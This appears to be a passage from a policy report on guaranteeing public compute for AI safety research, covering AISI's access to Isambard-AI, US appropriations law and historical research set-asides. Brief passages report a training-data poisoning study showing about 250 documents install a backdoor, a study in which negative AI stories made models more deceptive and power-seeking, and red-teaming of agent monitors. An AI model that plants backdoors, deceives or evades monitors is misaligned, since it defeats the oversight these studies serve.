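Safety research's share of all Anthropic's compute must be lower than its share of research compute. Gan cites an estimate that research took about 60 percent of the company's compute spending in 2025. If that held in July, safety research used about 3.6 percent of the total. Gan's starting point of 5 percent of all compute is more generous than Anthropic's figure of about 6 percent of research compute, because it equals 9 percent of research compute in his model.

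A single week may also be unusual, since a big training run could lower the safety share for a few weeks and a round of tests before a release could raise it. Anthropic points out that the share is not a direct measure of effort because safety research generally needs less compute than training frontier models, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). That is fair, but a laboratory director would use the same argument to defend a reserve that had shrunk. Automated alignment research weakens the argument, because agents turn compute into research labor.

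Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a number that others could criticize, and it plans to let outside evaluators verify such figures from inside the company. But Anthropic states in its registration statement for selling shares, which Gan quotes, that it assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so the evaluators may have to break down compute by workload before they can check the figures. Outsiders have little other evidence. Finke, in *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, tried to measure the companies' safety shares from their research blog posts, but a reader pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate site, which the count probably missed.

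Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every workload with its GPU-hours, chip type, user, model and purpose, then publish totals. Their example lists monitoring separately from research, which would have made OpenAI's two 20 percent figures easy to tell apart. They think a company could defeat the basic version, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even if it tried. That is accurate enough to verify a slowdown, which is their purpose, because capability research in their example falls from 66 to 20 percent of compute. But if the error is a share of all compute, it is larger than a 5 percent safety reserve.

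Classification is easier for DOE's laboratories because they already charge each job to a project with a written proposal. Reviewers would have to classify perhaps 20 projects rather than millions of jobs. If the 20 projects were of equal size and reviewers disagreed about three, the genuine fraction would be uncertain by 15 percentage points, a much smaller error than leaving Solstice out of the baseline.

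## Britain's guaranteed compute for the AI Security Institute

Britain has come closer than any other country to reserving time on public supercomputers for AI safety. In July 2025 its government guaranteed dedicated compute for the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the guarantee still stands. The government has not published how much compute it guaranteed, so outsiders can't calculate what share has been delivered.

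### What the government promised

The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), guarantees the AI Security Institute (AISI) compute on the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a national pool of AI supercomputers. DSIT was then responsible for AISI and also paid for the supercomputers. At the time, AIRR consisted of Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia GPUs, and Dawn in Cambridge, with 1,024 Intel GPUs.

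Action 4 of the roadmap describes a new division of the AIRR's time, with one track for short projects by any academic, company or public body and another for scientific missions such as fusion and medical research. Action 5 adds dedicated tracks for AISI and for the Sovereign AI Unit, a state-backed fund that invests in British AI start-ups. DSIT wrote that both would have "the sustained capacity they need". AISI would use its capacity to evaluate and red-team models and to analyze the risks of the most advanced ones.

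DSIT did not specify a share, a number of GPU-hours, a machine or an end date, but it gave AISI the right to decide how to use its capacity. This is an advantage over the American programs, because AISI's researchers don't need a DOE sponsor or a panel's approval. DSIT did not explain who decides how much capacity AISI gets. DSIT most likely decides this with UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder. According to Williams and Alam (2024), in *Isambard IAM and Cybersecurity*, the grant terms for Isambard-AI gave UKRI "discretion as to use and prioritisation".

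The guarantee has little legal weight. The roadmap is a policy paper that ministers presented to Parliament, and AISI could hardly sue its own department if it received fewer hours than promised. Action 4 allows the government to use the AIRR quickly in a crisis, including a security crisis, and makes no exception for AISI's track. DSIT said the allocation model would keep changing and planned to rewrite the whole roadmap in 2030.

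Other official statements add no detail. Ministers told Parliament in July 2025 that AISI would have dedicated access but gave no figure. The industry association techUK welcomed the roadmap but said "more detail is needed" on the allocations. Andy Burnham has since replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and the government's website now labels the roadmap as a publication of the Starmer government. The label doesn't cancel the guarantee, but a new minister could drop it without asking Parliament to repeal a law.

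### The other claims on Isambard-AI

The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS) runs Isambard-AI, but its *Applying for Access* says that outside bodies make every award and that BriCS cannot extend one. The document lists routes through UKRI, Sovereign AI and the University of Bristol but none through AISI, probably because AISI picks its own projects.

The sizes of the other awards are public and come from BriCS's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*, the UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) and the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

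| Route | GPU-hours per project | Open to |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 over 3 months | Researchers in any UK organisation |
| Rapid Access | Up to 20,000 over 3 months | Small and medium-sized companies |
| AI for Science call, late 2025 | 200,000 to 1 million | Projects in priority scientific fields |
| AI Open Access, 2026 | 50,000 to 1.4 million over 6 or 12 months | Projects in priority scientific fields |
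| Sovereign AI | Up to 1 million | Start-ups that the fund backs |
| AISI | Not published | AISI and its partners |

Isambard-AI's 5,448 GPUs would supply about 47.7 million GPU-hours a year if they all ran continuously for 8,760 hours. The largest open-access award is about 3 percent of that. The first six start-ups to receive time through Sovereign AI could use up to 6 million GPU-hours between them, or about an eighth of the annual total if they used it all in one year. In April 2026 the UK government was discussing access with around 30 more firms.

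Demand from start-ups then rose sharply. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported more than 200 applications in three months, requesting over 67 million GPU-hours, or 1.4 times Isambard-AI's annual capacity. The fund said it would double the compute available to its start-ups. Isambard-AI did not grow, so the extra hours must come from other users, idle time or another machine. AISI's allocation is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether it has shrunk to make room.

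Scientists also have reason to worry about access. An official evaluation by the consultants London Economics found that the AIRR had enough capacity for its users during the early period studied. But *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the evaluators also warned that demand was starting to reach the system's limits as Sovereign AI's allocations arrived. The university says every call for time on Isambard-AI so far has been oversubscribed.

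Defense also has a claim, though a smaller one than in the United States. In June 2025 the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) invited university and public-sector researchers to apply in four areas, including AI for defense and national security. AI safety was not one of the four, though a safety project could perhaps have qualified as fundamental AI research.

The government can also take compute time back from projects that already have it. In UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, the 2026 open-access call, UKRI and DSIT reserve the right to pause a project to make way for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements". They promise as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling, but do not promise replacement hours. AISI could benefit from this rule if a dangerous model appeared and AISI's tests of it counted as urgent. It could also lose time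 to another organisation's urgent work, unless its agreement with DSIT prevents that.

### What AISI has run there

AISI has had access to Isambard from the beginning. Computer Weekly's *Bristol goes live with UK AI supercomputer* named it as a user of the first phase, which opened in 2024 with 168 GPUs. In slides from April 2024, Williams and Alam listed the institute, UKRI's schemes and the university's own share among the claims Isambard's managers would have to handle. The 2025 guarantee therefore put into writing an arrangement that already existed in some form.

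Two AISI projects are public, and both involved training language models from scratch. In the first, AISI worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute to measure how many malicious documents an attacker must slip into a model's training data to install a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trigger sets off. According to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*, about 250 documents were enough across a wide range of model sizes. Most people had assumed that bigger models would need proportionally more.

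The second project, by Geodesic Research with AISI, tested whether stories about AI affect how a model behaves. The team wrote fake news, research articles and fiction that portrayed AI positively or negatively, then mixed them into the training data. The negative material made models more deceptive and power-seeking. The positive material reduced both tendencies, and its effect was strong even when it made up 0.1 percent of the data.

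The two projects are good examples of what a reserve is for, since both needed many training runs with planted differences. Emma Hindley, who helps run public compute at DSIT, and the BriCS director both singled them out in the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*.

But the university does not give GPU-hours for either project, or say whether the time came from AISI's dedicated track. It does for several others, including 50,000 for a financial forecasting study, 180,000 for research on human movement and more than half a million for language models in Welsh and other British languages. AISI, the department and Parliament do not appear to have published the institute's total either. The closest comparison is the start-ups' access, which Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups* valued at about £20 million a year before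 Sovereign AI doubled it.

AISI could have a good reason to keep some tests secret, since a list of jobs might reveal which model it was examining before release. But an annual total would reveal very little. The most likely reason no total has been published is that nobody has required one.

### A share or an amount

DSIT plans to expand the AIRR from 21 AI exaflops in 2025 to 420 in 2030. (AI exaflops count low-precision arithmetic, as the larger figures for Lux do.) Suppose AISI had a tenth of the 2025 capacity, or 2.1 exaflops, equivalent to about 545 of Isambard-AI's GPUs. If the government had promised that fixed amount, AISI would have 0.5 percent of the AIRR in 2030, whereas a promise of a tenth of total capacity would give it 42 exaflops, twice the capacity of the whole AIRR in 2025.

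Growth from 21 to 420 in five years means multiplying by about 1.82 each year:

| Year | Total (AI exaflops) | Fixed 2.1 exaflops as a share of the total | Constant 10 percent share, in exaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 21 | 10% | 2.1 |
| 2026 | 38 | 5.5% | 3.8 |
| 2027 | 70 | 3.0% | 7.0 |
| 2028 | 127 | 1.7% | 12.7 |
| 2029 | 231 | 0.9% | 23.1 |
| 2030 | 420 | 0.5% | 42.0 |

Actual capacity will grow in jumps as machines open, but the fixed amount would lose almost half its share each year on average. It would also become less useful, because the models AISI wants to study keep growing. Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th on the TOP500 list in the year to November 2026, according to Salmon.

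A share needs a baseline, and the AIRR's is already changing. In 2026 UKRI began offering time on another machine, Zenith, and in July the government added a call for cloud computing. The 2025 baseline is also unclear. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* credits Isambard-AI alone with more than 21 exaflops, the figure DSIT uses for the whole AIRR, so Dawn's capacity seems to have been left out or lost in rounding.

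A guaranteed share also provides less compute when total capacity falls. DSIT warned in 2025 that most of Britain's public research computers would reach the end of their lives within 18 months. If Isambard-AI retired before its successor was ready, a tenth of the remaining capacity might be very little, whereas a guarantee of a fixed amount would require the government to find that compute somewhere. An institute with a few hundred staff might also struggle to use 42 exaflops, and other users are likely to ask for idle machines. Teams of AI agents could help the institute use more of its allocation.

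A promise can combine the two. The reserve would be whichever is larger, a floor *F* or a share *s* of total capacity *C*:

reserve = max(*F*, *s* × *C*)

With a floor of 2.1 exaflops and a share of 5 percent, AISI would receive 2.1 exaflops until capacity reaches 42 exaflops, which would happen early in 2027 at the planned rate of growth. After that it would receive 5 percent of capacity, which would be 21 exaflops in 2030. The floor protects the reserve if the expansion is late, and the share keeps it from becoming trivial as capacity grows.

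DSIT's actual wording promises AISI the capacity it needs. In principle this is the most generous kind of promise, because AISI's needs could grow faster than the AIRR does. But somebody has to judge the need, probably an official who also has start-ups and scientists to satisfy. Demand from other users will not ease. Salmon reports a forecast by the consultancy Technopolis that British demand for AI compute will grow roughly thirtyfold by 2031, while the AIRR is planned to grow twentyfold by 2030.

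The only published amount for safety compute in Britain is Nvidia's October 2026 pledge of compute worth $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year. *Nvidia donerer regnekraft til KI-forskning i Storbritannia* (Meese, 2026) reports that it is for testing the safety of AI agents and helping British researchers strengthen safeguards. At an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, $50 million would buy 20 million hours a year, about two-fifths of what Isambard-AI could supply. That may well exceed AISI's track, but The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) describes the pledge as support for academic laboratories, so AISI may receive little of it.

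Nvidia's pledge specifies an amount and an end date, so it is easier to check than the government's guarantee. If compute gets cheaper, the $50 million will buy more of it, though the AIRR's other users will benefit too. However, a donor can end its pledge whenever it wants, and Nvidia sells chips to the companies whose models the researchers would be testing.

### From safety to security

AISI began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime. Ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Five months later the roadmap guaranteed the institute compute. It kept its access to Isambard-AI throughout.

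AISI kept its compute when its mission changed. No one had to reduce its hours or amend an agreement, because the compute is guaranteed to the organisation. AISI allocates its capacity according to its mission, and its pages describe it as a directorate of the department, so a minister who changes the mission also changes what the compute is used for.

For example, a reserve of 545 GPUs might spend 80 percent of its time on alignment and interpretability and 20 percent on testing what models can do for hackers. If a new mission reversed those proportions, alignment and interpretability would drop from the equivalent of 436 GPUs to 109. The laboratory would still report that the institute received every hour. In the delivered-share formula, the loss would appear only in the last factor, the fraction actually used for safety work.

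It is hard to tell how far this has happened at AISI. Much of its 2026 output is about cybersecurity, including comparisons of open and closed models and a joint assessment with its American counterpart of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. However, its Control Red Team does safety research, testing the monitors that are meant to catch misbehaving AI agents. Publications are also a poor guide to compute use, because AISI can test a company's model on the company's own servers, whereas experiments that train models from scratch need a supercomputer. Of its two known projects on Isambard-AI, the Geodesic study is about alignment, and the poisoning study is about both safety and security.

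The change of focus may have protected the compute. Ministers who worry about cyberattacks have a reason to keep funding an institute that studies them, while alignment is harder to explain to a finance ministry. Supporters of a safety reserve might reasonably accept some security work in return for a stronger political position, but they would still want to know how much they were accepting.

Safety has also become less visible in the AIRR's open competitions. A draft of the access principles in Williams and Alam's 2024 slides listed "AI safety and understanding" as an example of strategic research. The 2026 open-access call lists six priority areas, from materials to quantum technology, and fit with these areas is one of the four criteria. Applicants review one another's proposals, and UKRI chooses partly at random among those that score well enough. A university team studying deception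 in AI models would have to present its work as AI for scientific discovery or, like Geodesic, find a partner at AISI. A dedicated safety track can make this worse if officials assume it covers all safety research.

One remedy is for the government to specify what the guaranteed compute is for, as well as the amount. For example, it could guarantee that at least half of AISI's compute hours go to research on how AI systems behave and how to correct them, and publish the hours used in each category every year. A minister could still change the proportions, but would have to do it openly.

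### What would carry over to the United States

The most useful British idea is to give a safety body its own block of computing time and let it choose the projects. An American version would avoid INCITE's annual deadlines and large-job requirements, and researchers could respond when a new model came out. It would also let a safety team bring in outside partners, as AISI did with Geodesic.

The United States would have difficulty finding a body to hold a similar block of compute. In Britain one department was responsible for AISI, Sovereign AI and the AIRR, so a single minister could promise compute from one to another. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the Commerce Department, while DOE owns the machines. The two departments would need an agreement under which DOE gave up computing hours for another department's mission. DOE could instead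 create a safety group at one of its laboratories, which would be simpler but would put the group under the same managers who have to meet the demands of Genesis.

An institute's purpose is at least as likely to change in the United States as in Britain. The US AI Safety Institute has been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If DOE had guaranteed the institute a tenth of Frontier in 2024 without defining the work, those 6.2 million node-hours a year would now belong to a body with different priorities.

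Isambard-AI also has fewer owners with a claim on its computing time. The government put £225 million into it, and no company took half the machine, as AMD and other partners did with Lux. This may change with the next AIRR machines, which DSIT wants public-private partnerships to build and possibly operate. Isambard-AI is also less likely to be moved onto a classified network, as Los Alamos did with Venado, because it is not attached to a weapons laboratory and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment has its own computing site at Aldermaston.

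American machines are larger, so even a small share would be valuable. Five percent of Solstice would have nearly as many GPUs as all of Isambard-AI. But more GPUs alone would not give a safety team access to the strongest models. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. Its access also depends on the US government. Meese reports that President Trump had barred American AI companies from testing their models at AISI and lifted the ban in October 2026, the same week as Nvidia's pledge. During the ban, AISI could not have run some of its most important tests, however much compute it had. An American reserve would not face a foreign government's ban, but the US government could impose a similar one.

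## Protecting a share by law and by budget

Congress has stronger tools than the policy paper behind Britain's guarantee, because it can order an agency to act and also control the money the agency uses to do so, but none of these tools is permanent. Three older American set-asides, for genome ethics, AIDS research and biodefense, show that whether a promise lasts depends only partly on its wording.

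### Six ways to write the promise

The table ranks the main tools from weakest to strongest, with sample wording for a reserve of 5 percent of computing time or $50 million a year.

| Tool | Sample wording | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Department policy | "The Office of Science will award 5 percent of its computing time to AI safety research." | The energy secretary, at any time |
| Committee report language | "The Committee directs the Department to award not less than 5 percent of its computing time to AI safety research." | DOE can legally ignore it |
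| Executive order | "The Secretary shall allocate 5 percent of computing time to AI safety research, subject to available appropriations." | Any later president |
| Authorizing law | "The Secretary shall make available not less than 5 percent of computing time for AI safety research." | Congress, by passing another law |
| Appropriation with a minimum | "Of the amounts made available for Science, not less than $50,000,000 shall be for AI safety computing." | Congress, in the next year's spending law |
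| Multi-year appropriation for one purpose | "$250,000,000, to remain available until September 30, 2032, only for AI safety computing." | Congress, by canceling or moving what is left |

A department policy is the quickest way to protect a share, since the energy secretary could issue one immediately. Such a policy sets INCITE's share of the open machines, so the program's minimum could become a maximum without a vote in Congress.

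The House and Senate appropriations committees publish reports explaining what they expect each agency to do with its money. This committee report language does not bind agencies the way a statute does, but it affects how they interpret spending laws (Aherne 2023, *Appropriations Report Language*). Agencies have a good reason to comply, because the same committees write their next budget, but a president can tell them not to. A 2008 executive order by George W. Bush, reprinted by CustomsMobile, requires agencies to base earmark spending (money directed to particular projects) on the text of laws, not on committee reports.

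An executive order binds DOE's officials because it is an instruction from the president they work for. But President Biden's order on AI lasted less than 15 months before his successor revoked it. If a president disliked the reserve, a supportive committee's report might protect it better than an earlier president's order, so the ranking of these two is debatable.

An authorizing law sets up a program and its rules and stays in force until Congress changes it, but it usually supplies no money. In 2013 Congress authorized up to $2.8 billion over five years for Project BioShield, which buys drugs and vaccines against biological, chemical and nuclear attacks. That was an average of $560 million a year, but Congress provided only $255 million for the first year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*. The lack of money matters less for a compute reserve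 because the machines already exist, so a law could order DOE to hand over hours without a new appropriation.

An appropriation supplies the money, and its wording determines how much DOE must or may spend. Agency lawyers look up the terms in *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law*, a guide from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. "Not less than $50 million" sets a floor, "not to exceed $50 million" sets a ceiling, and "only" sets both. Under "only", DOE could not spend the reserved money on anything else or add to it from the same account. "Not less than" is therefore the better wording for a reserve that is meant to grow.

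These rules govern money, whereas DOE gives away most of its machine time for free. If Congress reserved $50 million for safety computing, DOE could buy chips or cloud time with it and leave Frontier's allocations as they were. To reserve hours on Frontier through a spending law, Congress would have to attach a condition to the money that runs the machine:

> None of the funds made available by this Act may be used to operate Frontier after March 1 unless the Secretary has allocated at least 5 percent of its available node-hours to AI safety research.

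The Antideficiency Act bars an agency from spending money in violation of a condition like this, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* explains. A violation would shut down Frontier for everyone, so Congress would more plausibly hold back part of the secretary's office budget until DOE complied.

### Why a lump sum leaves DOE free

From 1978 to 1985 the Indian Health Service ran a program that diagnosed and treated disabled Native American children in the Southwest. No statute named the program, and the service paid for it out of the lump sum it received each year. The service then ended the treatment and moved the resources to a nationwide effort, and children who had lost their care sued.

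In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held that courts could not review an agency's decision about how to spend a lump-sum appropriation, because that decision was "committed to agency discretion by law". The agency can choose among any uses the law permits. The Court added that expectations in committee reports create no legal duty, though Congress can always write restrictions into the statute.

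DOE's science account is also largely a lump sum. If a committee requested a safety reserve in its report but the law did not mention one, DOE could open the reserve one year and close it the next. Researchers who had built their work around it would almost certainly lose if they sued.

Courts normally presume that people harmed by an arbitrary decision can sue. *Second-Class Administrative Law* (Lawrence, 2024) objects that *Lincoln* reverses this presumption for a category nobody has clearly defined. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026) criticizes appropriations law more broadly for letting Congress delegate very wide spending power and often exempting the results from judicial review. Both criticisms seem fair, but a safety group can't rely on them while *Lincoln* is still the law.

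Congress can make report language binding by citing it in the law itself. GAO examined the spending act for 2008, which cited provisions of an accompanying explanatory statement, and concluded that the affected agencies had to follow those provisions. In recent years, DOE's annual spending law has likewise required the department to spend its money according to a table of programs printed in the explanatory statement. A separate line for safety computing in that table would therefore bind DOE, unlike general praise for safety research elsewhere in the statement.

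A lump sum also doesn't entitle an agency to leave the money unspent. GAO's October 2026 decision *Department of Health and Human Services* concerned an agency that funds health care research. Its grant awards fell after the department laid off the staff who administered them. GAO agreed that the agency had wide discretion over its lump sum but found that the department had broken the law by withholding the money, because the agency still had to spend it on some permitted purpose.

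This could easily happen to a safety reserve. DOE could keep the reserve's budget intact but dismiss the few people who review proposals and help teams run their code. GAO's reasoning would count against DOE if the money then went unspent, but not if DOE spent it on fusion codes. The decision also came a year after the end of fiscal 2025, the year for which Congress had provided the money at issue.

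### Moving money and refusing to spend it

An agency can transfer money from one appropriation account to another only if a law allows it. Agencies can generally reprogram money, which means moving it between purposes within one account, unless Congress has restricted them. DOE's spending law has required the department to get the appropriations committees' approval before it changes a program's funding by more than $5 million or 10 percent, whichever is less.

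If safety computing had its own $50 million line in the table, DOE could take up to $5 million from it without asking Congress. If the reserve were instead one project inside the line for Advanced Scientific Computing Research, which is about $1 billion a year, DOE could move all $50 million to other computing projects, because the total for the line would not change. A "not less than" clause in the law would prevent both, because an agency can't reprogram money below a floor set by statute.

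The president can also ask Congress to cancel an appropriation and, under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, withhold the money for 45 days while Congress decides. If Congress does nothing, the president must release the money. President Trump has twice sent such a request so late that the money would expire before the 45 days ended, a tactic called a pocket rescission.

President Trump used this tactic in 2025 on $4.9 billion of foreign aid, the first time it had been used in almost 50 years. On 25 September 2026 he used it on $810 million of domestic money for health, education and other programs (Roll Call, *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says*, 2026). Only five days of the fiscal year remained, and the House was out of session until after the November election (Freking, *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*, 2026).

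GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) concluded that the act does not let a president withhold money past its expiry date. CBS News' *Trump cancels nearly $1 billion in spending approved by Congress* (2026) reported that some lawmakers in both parties also called the cancellation illegal. But GAO's opinions do not release money. GAO can sue, but it has done so under this act only once, in the 1970s. Talking Points Memo's *One Agency Has Been Calling Out Trump’s Illegal Impoundment* warned that GAO's role as a critic might soon change. GAO's two rulings in the fall of 2026 suggest that it has not changed yet.

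Court rulings have been mixed. The Supreme Court declined to block the 2025 cancellation, and Freking reports that the president's authority over foreign affairs weighed heavily in its decision. That reason would not obviously apply to a laboratory in Tennessee. But the Court also thought that, at that early stage, the government had made a good enough case that the 1974 act barred the aid groups from suing. If that view holds, a safety team that lost its money might have to wait for GAO to sue.

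Lower courts have been firmer about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which gets its money from the Federal Reserve. In September 2026 a federal judge ruled that the administration's attempt to halt the bureau's funding, which began in 2025, was unlawful and unconstitutional. Two other judges had reached similar decisions (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*). A safety team that won its case after a similar delay might have lost its staff and the chance to study a generation of models.

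A pocket rescission works only in the last 45 days before money expires. Annual money is therefore exposed every August and September, and five-year money only in the last of its five years. DOE's main science account is safer still, because Congress usually provides most of it "to remain available until expended", with no expiry date. Slower methods, such as delaying contracts or cutting staff, would still work against it.

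A smaller problem is that stopgap laws generally continue the previous year's funding and conditions and bar agencies from starting new programs. A reserve already in DOE's spending law would carry over from one stopgap to the next, but a new reserve would have to wait for a full-year bill. DOE is currently funded by a stopgap.

### Three set-asides and what became of them

| Set-aside | Size | Legal basis | Outcome |
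|---|---|---|---|
| Genome ethics | At least 5% of the genome institute's research money ($23.5 million in 2023) | Authorizing law since 1993 | Still running |
| AIDS research | 10% of the National Institutes of Health budget (about $3 billion in 2015) | Informal agreement and annual budget language | Ended in December 2015 |
| Project BioShield | $5.593 billion for 2004–2013 | Advance appropriation for one purpose | Congress moved or canceled 41% |

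The Human Genome Project set up a program in 1990 to study its ethical, legal and social implications. Congress wrote the program's share into law in June 1993, according to the history in Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. § 287c*. The law, as published on govinfo, requires the director of what is now the National Human Genome Research Institute to make available "not less than 5 percent" of the institute's genome funding for these studies. The minimum does not apply in a year when too few ethics proposals pass review, if the director certifies this to Congress.

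The share continued after the Human Genome Project finished in 2003. In May 2026, NHGRI's *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research* proposed continuing the grants with only minor changes, for projects lasting up to five years. The program has run for 36 years.

The institute counts the 5 percent against its extramural budget, the money it gives to outside researchers, according to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). The ethics program's $23.53 million for 2023 implies a base of about $471 million. Congress gave the institute about $663 million that year, and 5 percent of that would have been $33 million, almost $10 million more than the program received. The program's share of the whole budget was about 3.5 percent. The law's wording on the baseline is ambiguous, and the institute's reading is defensible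 because much of the genome work the law lists consists of funding and coordinating other people's research.

AIDS research received a much larger share on a much weaker legal basis. In the early 1990s, Congress and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, informally agreed that AIDS would get about 10 percent of NIH's budget. Most people with AIDS then survived less than a year after diagnosis, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Less funding for AIDS*. Congress repeated the 10 percent instruction in its annual budget language, and the agreement lasted about 25 years.

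*Statement on NIH Efforts to Focus Research to End the AIDS Pandemic* (2015), by then NIH director Collins, said that people with HIV could live almost a normal lifespan if they started treatment promptly. Patient groups and some members of Congress were asking why AIDS got far more money than heart disease or Alzheimer's, which kill more people. Congress dropped the budget language. In December 2015 NIH announced that it would stop reserving 10 percent of its budget for AIDS research and redirect $65 million of that year's AIDS grants, according to KFF's *NIH Announces Plans To Drop 10% Budget Set-Aside For HIV/AIDS Research*. Treatment Action Group's *Countering Threats to AIDS Research at NIH* (2016) called this an alarming shakeup, but the activists had no law to invoke.

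Every NIH institute had to spend its AIDS allocation each year, so some stretched the definition of HIV research and others accepted weaker proposals. Managers of a safety reserve would face the same pressure, which is a good argument for letting them return hours when good proposals run out.

Afterward, NIH kept spending about $3 billion a year on AIDS research. Its total budget grew from about $30 billion in 2015 to more than $41 billion in 2020, so the share for AIDS fell to a little over 7 percent. A fixed number of British exaflops would likewise become a smaller share of the total as computing capacity grew.

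Project BioShield had the strongest wording of the three. Drug companies had little reason to develop treatments for smallpox or anthrax attacks that might never come, so Congress promised them a buyer and provided ten years of funding in advance. The law limited the fund to buying these products and ruled out other uses, such as development grants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield*.

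Later Congresses passed new laws that overrode it:

| Use of the money taken from BioShield | Amount | Fiscal years |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced development of countermeasures | $1,825 million | 2009–2013 |
| Basic research on biodefense and new infections | $304 million | 2010 |
| Pandemic flu | $137 million | 2009 |
| Canceled outright | $25 million | 2004–2005 |
| Total | $2,291 million | |

Almost all the losses came in the second half of the program. The Department of Health and Human Services committed an average of $330 million a year to purchases, against the $560 million Congress had planned, so a large balance built up, which Congress then redirected to other uses. When the ten years ended, the program went back to annual appropriations, starting at less than half the planned yearly amount.

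Eighty percent of the money Congress took went to developing the same kinds of drugs and vaccines, which the program could not buy until they existed. Much of this may have been sensible, but Congress had specifically excluded development from the fund, and five years later it made development the fund's second-largest use. The equivalent for a safety reserve would be a transfer to AI reliability research at Genesis, which officials could defend in much the same way.

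The Congressional Research Service warned that a longer advance appropriation makes it more likely that a future Congress will take the money. Multi-year funding therefore protects a reserve from the president but exposes it to Congress. The best defense is probably to commit the money quickly, because Congress can move much less of it once DOE has signed a contract for a machine. Hours on a running machine can't be saved up, so they leave no balance for Congress to take.

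### Why the smallest set-aside lasted

Only one of the three survived intact, so any lesson is tentative. The genome share has a clear legal advantage over the AIDS share because it is in a permanent statute. Congress would have to pass a law to end it, whereas the AIDS share ended when Congress left something out. The genome share is also a percentage, so it grows with the institute's budget and never builds up a large unspent balance.

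A reserve's size may affect its survival as much as its legal protection does. The genome program costs about as much in a year as NIH spends on AIDS in three days, so hardly anyone would gain much by taking its money. The AIDS and BioShield funds were large enough to pay for other people's priorities. A tenth of Frontier is worth tens of millions of dollars a year, much closer to the size of the genome program than to that of those funds. But five percent of all DOE's future AI machines could be worth far more, and a reserve that large would need stronger allies and legal wording.

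The genome program also has a group of researchers in history, law and other fields who depend on its grants and would notice if they stopped. AIDS research had a far more powerful lobby, which helps explain why an informal agreement lasted 25 years. AI safety researchers would start without a statute or decades of grants, so protecting their share would depend more on a law at first.

### A model clause

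A safety reserve could use the genome law's minimum and its exception for years with too few good proposals. The clause below would belong in an authorizing law so that it stays in force from year to year.

> (a) *Baseline.* "Covered capacity" means the computing capacity available to the Department on every supercomputer it owns, leases or shares, including any that begins operating after this section becomes law. It excludes computers built solely for classified work. A computer that has done unclassified work remains covered if the Department moves it to a classified network. (b) *Share.* Each fiscal year the Secretary shall make available at least 5 percent of covered capacity, measured in 8-bit operations, for AI safety research on unclassified computers. The Secretary may provide less only after certifying to Congress that too few proposals passed peer review. (c) *Definition.* "AI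 safety research" means research whose main purpose is to learn how AI systems depart from their developers' intentions, or how to detect, prevent or correct such departures. Work that already receives computing time from another Department program does not count toward the share. (d) *Reporting.* By December 31 each year the Secretary shall publish, for each covered computer, its total capacity; the hours awarded to, used by and taken from AI safety research; the reason for each reduction; and the average wait for safety jobs and for other jobs of the same size. (e) *Expiry.* This section has no expiry date. Every five years the Comptroller General shall review the share and recommend whether Congress should change it.

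The Comptroller General is the head of GAO. Each part deals with a different way in which a reserve can shrink:

| Part | Loss it blocks | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | New machines outside the promise; a machine's move to a classified network | A company could take a larger part of a shared machine |
| Share | "Up to" wording; a reserve made of old, slow chips | DOE could certify a shortage of proposals after a half-hearted call |
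| Definition | Other programs' projects under a safety label | New projects that use the right words and teach little |
| Reporting | Hidden cuts and long queues | DOE could report the losses and carry on |
| Expiry | A quiet end when a deadline passes | Congress could repeal the section |

The choice of baseline would make the biggest difference in hours. If DOE keeps half of Lux, Equinox and Solstice and all of Frontier and Aurora, 5 percent of its capacity on the five machines would be about 8,000 GPUs, compared with 5,150 if the promise named only Frontier and Aurora.

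Part (e) sets no end date, although Congress often gives new programs one so that it has to reconsider them. That practice is reasonable, since the case for a set-aside can weaken over time, as it did for AIDS research. But BioShield's funding fell to less than half its planned level when its ten years ran out, while the genome share has survived without a deadline. A regular review lets Congress change the share without ending it by accident. If Congress insisted on an end date, the date should fall well after DOE's next machines are due, so that the reserve covers them for most of their lives.

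The clause doesn't provide staff, storage or access to models. Congress could fund these by adding one sentence to an appropriation: "Of the amounts made available for Science, not less than $10,000,000 shall be for staff, data storage and model access for AI safety research." It would have to repeat the sentence every year, so this is the weaker of the two protections. Emergency use also needs separate rules on when DOE can take hours back and what it has to return.

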